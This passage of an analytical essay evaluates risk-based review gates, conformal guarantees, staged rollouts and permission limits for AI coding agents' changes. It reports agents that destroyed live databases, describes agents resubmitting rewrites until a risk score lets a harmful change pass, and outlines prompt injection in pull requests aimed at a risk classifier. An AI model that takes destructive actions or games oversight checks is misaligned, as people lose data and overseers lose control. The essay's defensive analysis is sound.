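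Agents have already destroyed data. In April, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that, according to the founder of the software company PocketOS, a coding agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. In July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed data in a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of it, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. In both cases the agent acted directly on the database, so a gate for code changes would not have checked the action. But an agent can put the same command in a script that is merged like any other code change.

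#### What an impact set adds

A risk score estimates p. An impact set can help to estimate H, because it lists the parts that might fail, and a company can attach a cost to each. Suppose a failed checkout costs the shop $90,000, a failed export $10,000, failed refunds $3,000 and a failed stock check $2,000. The tool from the first section lists checkout, stock and refund, for a possible harm of $95,000. The change actually affects checkout and export, for a possible harm of $100,000. The tool's recall is only 1/2, but it found checkout, which accounts for most of the harm.

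If the graph had lacked the arrow from checkout instead, the same recall of 1/2 would have led to a serious error. Export, stock and refund add up to $15,000, which raises the threshold from 0.17% to 1.1% and lets the change through. Ripple's recall on bug fixes was 36%. A tool with that recall, and no better at finding important parts, would leave checkout off the list nearly two times in three.

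False alarms make the estimate of harm, H, too high and lead to some needless reviews at $50 each, while a miss can make H several times too low. So it makes sense to let an impact set raise H above a default but not lower it, since a small set may only mean that the tool missed something.

### More changes, combined changes and repeated attempts

The formula treats each change separately, so the number of changes doesn't appear in it. If agents produced ten times as many changes with the same risk, the threshold would stay at 0.17% and the company would hold the same share of changes, but totals such as the number of changes held would be about ten times as large.

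In Meta's test period of about three months, holding half of the changes would have required 90,526 reviews. At 42 minutes each, that is full-time work for roughly 120 people. Ten times as many changes would require about 1,200. If the company can't find that many reviewers, either each review takes time from another that may matter more, or the reviewers hurry and q falls.

Even with enough reviewers, the gate can't keep incidents from rising as the volume of changes grows. With a q of 0.3, holding the riskier half of changes for review leaves 224 of Meta's 305 incidents. At ten times the volume, it leaves 2,240, and reviewing every change would still leave 2,135.

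Rare disasters also become likely as changes accumulate. If one change in a million causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17% over 181,052 changes and 84% over ten times as many.

#### Changes that are safe one at a time

Suppose an agent moves the shop's payment records to a new system in ten steps, each with a 0.1% chance of causing an incident. Each step is below the 0.17% threshold for review, so the gate lets all ten through. Together they have about a 1% chance of causing an incident, and a $50 review of the whole plan would prevent $300 of harm on average. A gate should therefore also score the risk of the whole task, or of everything an agent has changed in the same area that week.

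Adding up the risks of individual changes doesn't help when the harm comes from their combination. Suppose one agent cuts the client's timeout to five seconds when payments take two seconds. Another agent moves payments to cheaper servers, where they take six seconds, so they now time out. Either change would be harmless alone, and a reviewer who reads one may not know about the other. Such cases also damage the data used to train a risk score. Adams and colleagues note that it can be hard to attribute an incident correctly when several changes land close together.

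#### Changes revised until they pass

Meta shows authors the reasons for a score and what they could do to lower it. That is useful if the author makes the change safer. But an agent can also easily rewrite a change many times and keep the first version that passes, whether or not it is safer.

Take the gate that holds the riskier half. A harmful change has an 11.5% chance of landing in the safe half at the first attempt. If every rewrite kept the fault but received a fresh, independent score, the chance of passing at least once in k attempts would be

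1 − 0.885^k

A harmful change would have a 46% chance of passing within five attempts and a 71% chance within ten. Nearly all harmless changes would also pass within ten, so about one in 840 of the changes that passed would be harmful, instead of one in 2,600. The scores of similar versions aren't independent, so blind rewriting would take more attempts than these figures imply. An agent that learned which features lower the score, such as a longer test plan, could get a harmful change through faster. A company can limit the damage by keeping the first version's score and by sending a change to a person after two or three failed attempts.

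### Methods that promise a bounded error rate

A company might prefer a guarantee to an estimate. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that offers one without assuming that the model is any good. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from n past cases with known outcomes and a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. At a gate, λ could be the share of changes held. Each case has a loss, which must never exceed some limit B and must never rise as λ rises. The method picks the smallest λ for which

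(n / (n + 1)) × average past loss + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The term B / (n + 1) allows for the worst possible outcome on that case.

To apply this to Meta's test set, let the loss be 1 if a harmful change lands without review and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. Holding the riskier half of changes gives 35 losses, and (35 + 1) / 181,053 is just under 0.02%. The company could therefore promise that at most 0.02% of future changes will be harmful and get past the gate. It could instead limit the share of harmful changes that the gate misses. Only the 305 harmful cases would then count, and by holding half of all changes the company could promise a limit of 12% but not 10%. To promise 1%, it would need at least 99 past incidents, even if the gate had missed none of them.

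The method can also limit what an impact set leaves out. The loss is then the share of the actual impact set that the tool missed, and the tool lengthens its predicted list until the average loss is low enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues did the same with medical images of growths in the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of the affected area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%. For code, the list could grow until it covered most of the system, which would satisfy the guarantee but wouldn't help a reviewer.

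The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the next one could have come in any order. A new agent, a new kind of task or a holiday rush breaks that assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the bound then weakens to

α + B × (sum of the differences between each past case and the next)

Each difference here is a total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With 181,052 past cases, differences of 0.001% each add up to 1.8. The loss can't exceed 1, so a bound this loose guarantees nothing, even though the real error rate might hardly change. A company that knows how the mix of changes has shifted can give more weight to the past cases that resemble the new ones. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that aren't exchangeable.

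The original method gives protection only if the loss never rises as the gate tightens. A loss that counts both kinds of error, such as $50 for each held change plus the harm from each miss, may not meet this condition. Two papers relax it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) requires instead that adding one case barely affects the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) has the company choose from a fixed list of thresholds, which adds some risk that shrinks as the data grow.

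The limit B must cover the worst possible incident, so rare but very expensive incidents weaken the guarantee. If the worst incident could cost $1 billion, B / (n + 1) is about $5,500 even with all of Meta's test data. The method therefore can't guarantee an expected loss below about $5,500 per change, which is too high to be useful when a review costs $50. These methods can limit how often a gate lets a harmful change through, but not how much damage the worst one does.

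### The argument for risk-based gates

The case for landing low-risk changes without human review rests on four premises:

1. The consequences of a change leave usable signs before it lands.
2. A ranking learned from past changes also holds for agents' changes.
3. Review catches the faults in the changes that the gate holds.
4. People can cheaply undo the harmful changes that slip through.

The first two premises are about choosing the right changes to hold. Meta's results support the first on average, since the half of changes rated safest caused only 11.5% of the incidents, but an average is weak evidence about a fault that depends on December's traffic. The second premise has much weaker support, because people wrote nearly all of the changes in that test. If it is false, the gate may select changes little better than chance, and holding half of them would catch about half of the incidents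 instead of 88.5%.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) disputes the third premise, arguing that human review of AI-written code "provides no genuine assurance" and that agents can do the job better and at lower cost. If q were zero, holding a change for a person would only delay it. The claim of no assurance is too strong, because people in the experiments caught between 39% and 50% of planted faults. But the premise is weak wherever reviewers only glance at held changes, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that agents' pull requests often get no review at all. The objection also weakens the case against gates, because a company loses little by removing a poor review.

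The fourth premise can make up for failures of the others. If a revert takes minutes and leaves no lasting loss, a company can tolerate a mediocre score and tired reviewers. For a change that deletes data, the other three premises would have to hold almost perfectly, and no published test shows that they do. The argument is therefore much stronger for a change behind a switch that an engineer can turn off than for a database migration, even if both get the same score.

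## How risk-based gates work in practice

Meta runs the largest risk-based gate with published results, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). It automatically reviews some code changes, or diffs, and merges them without a person. Meta built it because code was arriving faster than people could review it, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Adams and colleagues report growth in both diffs per developer and diff size. If both increases apply to the same diffs, each developer now produces about three times as much code to review as a year earlier (1.51 × 2.06).

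### How a change gets through RADAR

RADAR first sorts changes by what produced them:

| Author of the change | What Meta vets beforehand | Default risk limit | Does a model read each diff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The script | None | No |
| Script that uses a language model | The script's settings | 20th percentile | Yes |
| RACER, Meta's upkeep agent | The record of each type of task | 20th percentile, or 50th for approved tasks | Yes |
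| Person | The author's role and experience | 5th percentile | Yes |

The limits are percentiles of the risk score, so a lower limit is stricter. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits. The default is stricter for people than for RACER, probably because RACER does routine tasks that Meta has already watched it do.

RACER works from runbooks, which are prepared prompts for one type of task. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, had few reverts and rejections, and landed a minimum number of diffs. Meta also sets a daily limit for each runbook, between 10 and 2,000 diffs, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive code.

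A runbook can have a clean record by luck. One that causes two incidents per thousand diffs, about Meta's average, has an 82% chance of landing 100 diffs without an incident. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 diffs without an incident. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of diffs that Meta requires.

RACER's diffs then have to pass every one of these checks:

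1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law and code that needs additional reviews.
2. The risk score must be within the runbook's limit.
3. A language model must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding logging, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security problem sends the diff to a person.
4. Automated validation, such as tests, must succeed.

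Approved diffs wait for a set time before landing, and a person can still reject them during the delay. For diffs written by people, RADAR can let the author land the diff before a human reviews it. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review.

The shop's timeout change might get through the gate. It breaks none of the fixed rules and passes the tests, so the outcome would depend on its risk score and on whether the model detected that several components share the default. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is right when it gives a confidence of 8.

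### How much safer are RADAR's changes?

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that its diffs have one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other diffs.

RADAR selects diffs for low risk, so those diffs should cause fewer incidents even if its checks don't help. In Meta's earlier test of the risk score, the safer half of diffs had about an eighth of the incident rate of the riskier half. Simple tasks and the exclusion of sensitive code could explain much of the remaining difference. The results also combine all the routes, so diffs from fixed scripts may have lowered the average incident rate, and we can't tell how safe the AI-written diffs were.

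The incident rate is a share of all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't land. If all the incidents came from landed diffs, the rate per landed diff would be 1.6 times as high, or about 1/31 of the rate for other diffs. On the same assumption, the revert rate would be just over half the rate for other diffs, instead of a third.

The safety figures also pool results from before and after Meta loosened the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile during the rollout. If other diffs cause two incidents per thousand, RADAR's diffs, at a fiftieth of that rate, caused about 21 incidents. Suppose 8 of them came from 400,000 diffs under the old limit and 13 from 135,290 under the new one. The incident rate would have risen almost fivefold, yet the pooled rate would still be a fiftieth of the rate for other diffs. The later diffs have also had less time to cause incidents.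 So these figures can't support the paper's conclusion that loosening the limit didn't reduce safety. They also can't show how many more diffs the new limit let through, because the paper gives the approval rate after the change (60.31%) but not before it.

The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a diff, which is impossible, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The reduction is about 77% if the figure means that human-reviewed diffs take 330% longer, or about 70% if it means that they take 3.3 times as long.

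Adams and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random, and other parts of the system changed at the same time as the risk limit. Engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, or revert a harmless diff as a precaution. People also use AI to write diffs that count as human-authored.

#### What a randomised test would need

Meta could test whether skipping human review does harm by randomly choosing which RADAR-approved diffs land immediately and which wait for a person to review them. It would then compare incidents, reverts and later repairs in the two groups over several months. The reviewed group would have to include diffs that reviewers stopped, because stopping them is part of what review achieves.

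Such a test would have to be very large. If p₁ and p₂ are the incident rates in the two groups, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

diffs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose RADAR's diffs cause 0.04 incidents per thousand and human review would halve that. Each group would need about 1.2 million diffs, and people would have to review all of the diffs in one group. A test of riskier diffs could be smaller. At one incident in 2,600, the rate in the safest half of Meta's earlier test, about 122,000 per group would be enough.

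Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* gives a smaller comparison. Vercel, which hosts websites, uses a language model to label each pull request as high or low risk, and low-risk ones can merge without review. None of the 671 that skipped review was reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 low-risk ones that people reviewed. This comparison is fairer than RADAR's because both groups had the same label, but pull requests weren't assigned to review at random. Authors may have asked for a review when they were unsure of their work. The numbers are also small enough that, at the reviewed group's revert rate, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no reverts in 671 pull requests.

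Small samples are even less informative about incidents. Bates reports no incidents after 500 AI approvals at the software company Customer.io in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. At Meta's average incident rate, there would be a 37% chance of no incidents in 500 changes.

A gate also removes some of the evidence that justified it, because people stop approving or rejecting a type of change once it merges automatically, as PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) points out. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling incidents, sorts changes into 50 groups by type of work and by impact, including how hard a change is to undo. It plans to have people review a sample of the changes that merge automatically, and suggests occasionally returning a whole group to full review. It had not yet let the system merge anything when it published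 this plan.

### A randomised trial of extra reviewers

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5%. Of these, 7,813 received an extra reviewer and the other 7,981 went through ordinary review. Authors in the first group also saw a warning if they tried to land a diff without dealing with the risk, but they could give a reason and land it anyway.

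| Outcome | Change with the extra reviewer |
|---|---|
| Final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Author abandoned the diff | +13.09% |
| Comments | +6.18% |
| Time from publication to landing | +0.45% |

These are relative changes. They show that the extra step changed what people did without slowing them down much. Random assignment makes this result more convincing than RADAR's before-and-after figures.

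However, the trial didn't measure incidents. A lower risk score is a weak substitute, since a longer test plan alone might lower it. The abandoned diffs could have been harmful changes or useful work. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not translate into fewer incidents.

Counting incidents would have been practical. At the 0.88% incident rate of the riskiest 5% of changes in Meta's earlier test, the group with ordinary review would have had about 70 incidents. If the extra reviewer prevented 30% of incidents, a trial of this size would have had about an even chance of detecting the reduction. Running the trial for 11 weeks instead of five would have raised that chance to about 80%.

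In a second trial, Meta chose the extra reviewer with a new method that favours people who know the code and the author. The recommended reviewers commented 9.94% more, but the number of diffs that ended below the high-risk threshold did not change significantly.

### Human review of every AI-assisted change

A company can also require a person to approve every AI-assisted change before it lands. Amazon reportedly planned to require senior engineers to approve such changes by less experienced colleagues, though it denies this. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note's concern that "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

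*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends human approval partly because a model that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistakes in both. People also want someone to be responsible for the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 200 people, about 60% described asking, before reviewing a change, for things like a human explanation, disclosure of AI use or a clear owner.

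Errors in a risk score or an impact set don't affect this policy, because it doesn't use either to choose what people review. Its success depends entirely on how many faults the reviewers catch. Senior engineers may catch more, but there are fewer of them, so they would have less time for each change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used data on 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers to study how code review changed at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

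| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests still got a human approval without any comment. An organization could therefore fully comply with a rule that every change needs approval while most changes get little scrutiny. A team at Google Cloud saw the same risk with smaller decisions, when developers who faced constant approval requests began to click "Approve" reflexively.

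He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones, so there was no sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure can miss defects and incidents, and that the share can stay low because the total number of pull requests is growing.

### Light gates and quick repair

Some teams accept that more faulty changes will land and concentrate on fixing them quickly. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that a small team at OpenAI built entirely with the company's coding agent, Codex. In five months, Codex wrote about a million lines of code, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review was optional, and agents did most of the reviewing.

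Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more code than people can read. The team merged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and later grew to seven engineers, who would merge about 25 a day at that rate. Reviewing those 25 would take more than 17 hours at 42 minutes each, the average review time in one experiment with professional developers.

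The team did keep some strict controls. Automated rules restrict which layers of the software can depend on which others, and agents regularly look for code that breaks the team's conventions and repair it. Before agents did this work, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code.

Under this policy, a risk score can miss harmful changes as long as someone notices the harm quickly and can undo it. That may be reasonable for an internal tool with hundreds of users, but Lopopolo gives no failure rates and writes that readers shouldn't assume the approach will work elsewhere without similar investment. The policy is a poor fit for the shop's payments, because fixing the code quickly doesn't refund a customer who was charged three times at checkout.

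The OpenAI team also often reruns tests that fail intermittently instead of letting them block a change. This saves time when the test itself is faulty, but a bug in the code can also cause intermittent failures. If a timing bug makes a test fail one time in five, a rerun has an 80% chance of passing.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company, which makes customer-service software, approves more than 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. Code reaches users an average of 12 minutes after merging. The AI reviewer refuses large changes because small ones are easier to understand and undo. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while releases doubled.

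Intercom also reports that AI-written backend code has a revert rate of 0.53%, compared with 5.39% for code written by people. The comparison isn't limited to similar tasks, so the difference may come from which changes people still write themselves. Intercom set a goal of doubling productivity in the same year as the company that He and colleagues studied, so the two accounts may not be independent evidence.

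### Staged rollout and automatic revert

During a staged rollout, a company can compare the first machines to get a change with those still running the old version. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov et al., 2026) describes a system that does this for every code and configuration change that goes live at Meta. Each service has health checks on measures such as crashes, errors and memory use. If a check fails, the rollout usually reverses automatically, but in some cases it pauses and an engineer is alerted.

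Applying a change to a few machines first can catch harm that nobody predicted. Suppose the shop first puts the five-second timeout on 1% of its machines, which together handle one order a minute. If a fifth of payments take eight seconds, the chance that none of the first 30 orders is slow is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. A check on failed payments would almost certainly have a failure to detect within half an hour. But if only one payment in 1,000 were slow, the chance of a slow one in that half hour would be only 3%.

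The retry storm is harder to catch early:

| Machines with the new timeout | Orders that time out per minute | Requests to payments per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 100.4 |
| 10% | 2 | 104 |
| 50% | 10 | 120 |
| 100% | 20 | 140 |

The payments service can handle 120 requests a minute, so it isn't overloaded until more than half of the machines have the new timeout. Both versions of checkout use this service, so once it slows down, the old version is affected too and comparing them is less useful.

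#### How much it catches

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports the best published figures, for a system that monitors rollouts in Microsoft's cloud. For rollouts to the control plane, the software that manages the cloud's resources, the system had a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8%. This is strong evidence that monitoring can detect most of the bad rollouts that engineers know about. Recall can't include harm that nobody traced to a rollout, though, so the true share of bad rollouts detected is probably lower.

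KL and colleagues say that Meta's system prevents a significant number of incidents each year, but they don't give the number or the share of harmful changes it catches. They report that Meta cut false positives from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. The figure appears to be the share of failed checks that were false alarms, since two engineers tested it by classifying 500 failures. Fewer false alarms keep engineers from ignoring the checks, but a company can also reduce them by making its checks less sensitive. To avoid that, engineers at Meta can try a new check on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, before they use it.

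#### What it misses

Some harm appears only after the company has stopped watching, as with Microsoft's July fix. In the shop, a daytime rollout would finish before the nightly export runs. Meta can't hold each release for long, because other releases are waiting behind it.

A change to one service can also break another that relies on it, as Microsoft explains. *ChangeRCA* argues that existing methods for detecting bad changes often fail to identify the right one because they ignore how faults spread. Meta uses past correlations between services to decide which other services' checks to run, but that data won't include a new connection.

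Health checks can also miss wrong results that look normal. If checkout saved prices in pounds instead of pence, requests could still succeed at the usual speed. To catch the error, someone would have to write a check on the saved prices.

*On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* (2018) notes that restoring an old script is easy to automate, but changes to data or its structure may need manual repair. Some data also bypasses the stages, as when Google's faulty policy spread around the world within seconds.

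Companies can revert some changes before release, too. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes SafeRevert, a Google system that automatically reverts changes that make tests fail. SafeRevert wouldn't revert the timeout change, which passes every test.

Staged rollout therefore tolerates missed predictions when the harm is quick, measurable and reversible. It also needs enough traffic in the early stages.

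### Limits on what an agent may touch

To guard against irreversible harm, a company can set fixed rules instead of relying on a prediction. Vercel requires human review of any change to certain protected files and any change to 100 or more files, regardless of the model's risk rating. The model labels 92% of security changes as high risk, so the other 8% could merge without review if no fixed rule covers them.

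Fixed rules also protect against deliberate attacks. Someone could hide instructions in a pull request to make the model label a risky change as low risk. Vercel's model can't run code or use tools, and it can only output one of two risk labels. A successful attack could still let a risky change merge without review, although Vercel says the worst outcome is one low-risk change doing so. The protected files are therefore an important second defence.

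Limiting which files an agent can edit doesn't stop it from deleting a live database directly, so its permissions must prevent that. The shop could let the agent edit the payment code in a sandbox without giving it access to customers' records. This protects the records even if every prediction about the agent's behaviour is wrong, as long as the permissions are correct.

Fixed limits protect only what someone chose in advance to protect. In Meta's code-freeze comparison, the risk models caught more incidents than the experts' list of sensitive code, so a list is a poor substitute for a risk score on ordinary changes. A list is more useful for the few places where a single mistake could do lasting damage.

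The list also has to include code that the sensitive parts rely on. If the shop protected only its payment code, the timeout change would still get through, because the agent edited the shared web client. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers should pay more attention to changes in files with ten or more callers. The web client has only three callers in the shop's graph, so that rule wouldn't flag the timeout change either.

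The shop could protect the code that handles payments and a short list of shared settings, including the client's timeout. Using its dependency graph to protect everything that payments rely on would include the client, but it would be less practical. An average program slice contains almost a third of the program, so a rule that followed every dependency could send a large share of harmless changes to reviewers.
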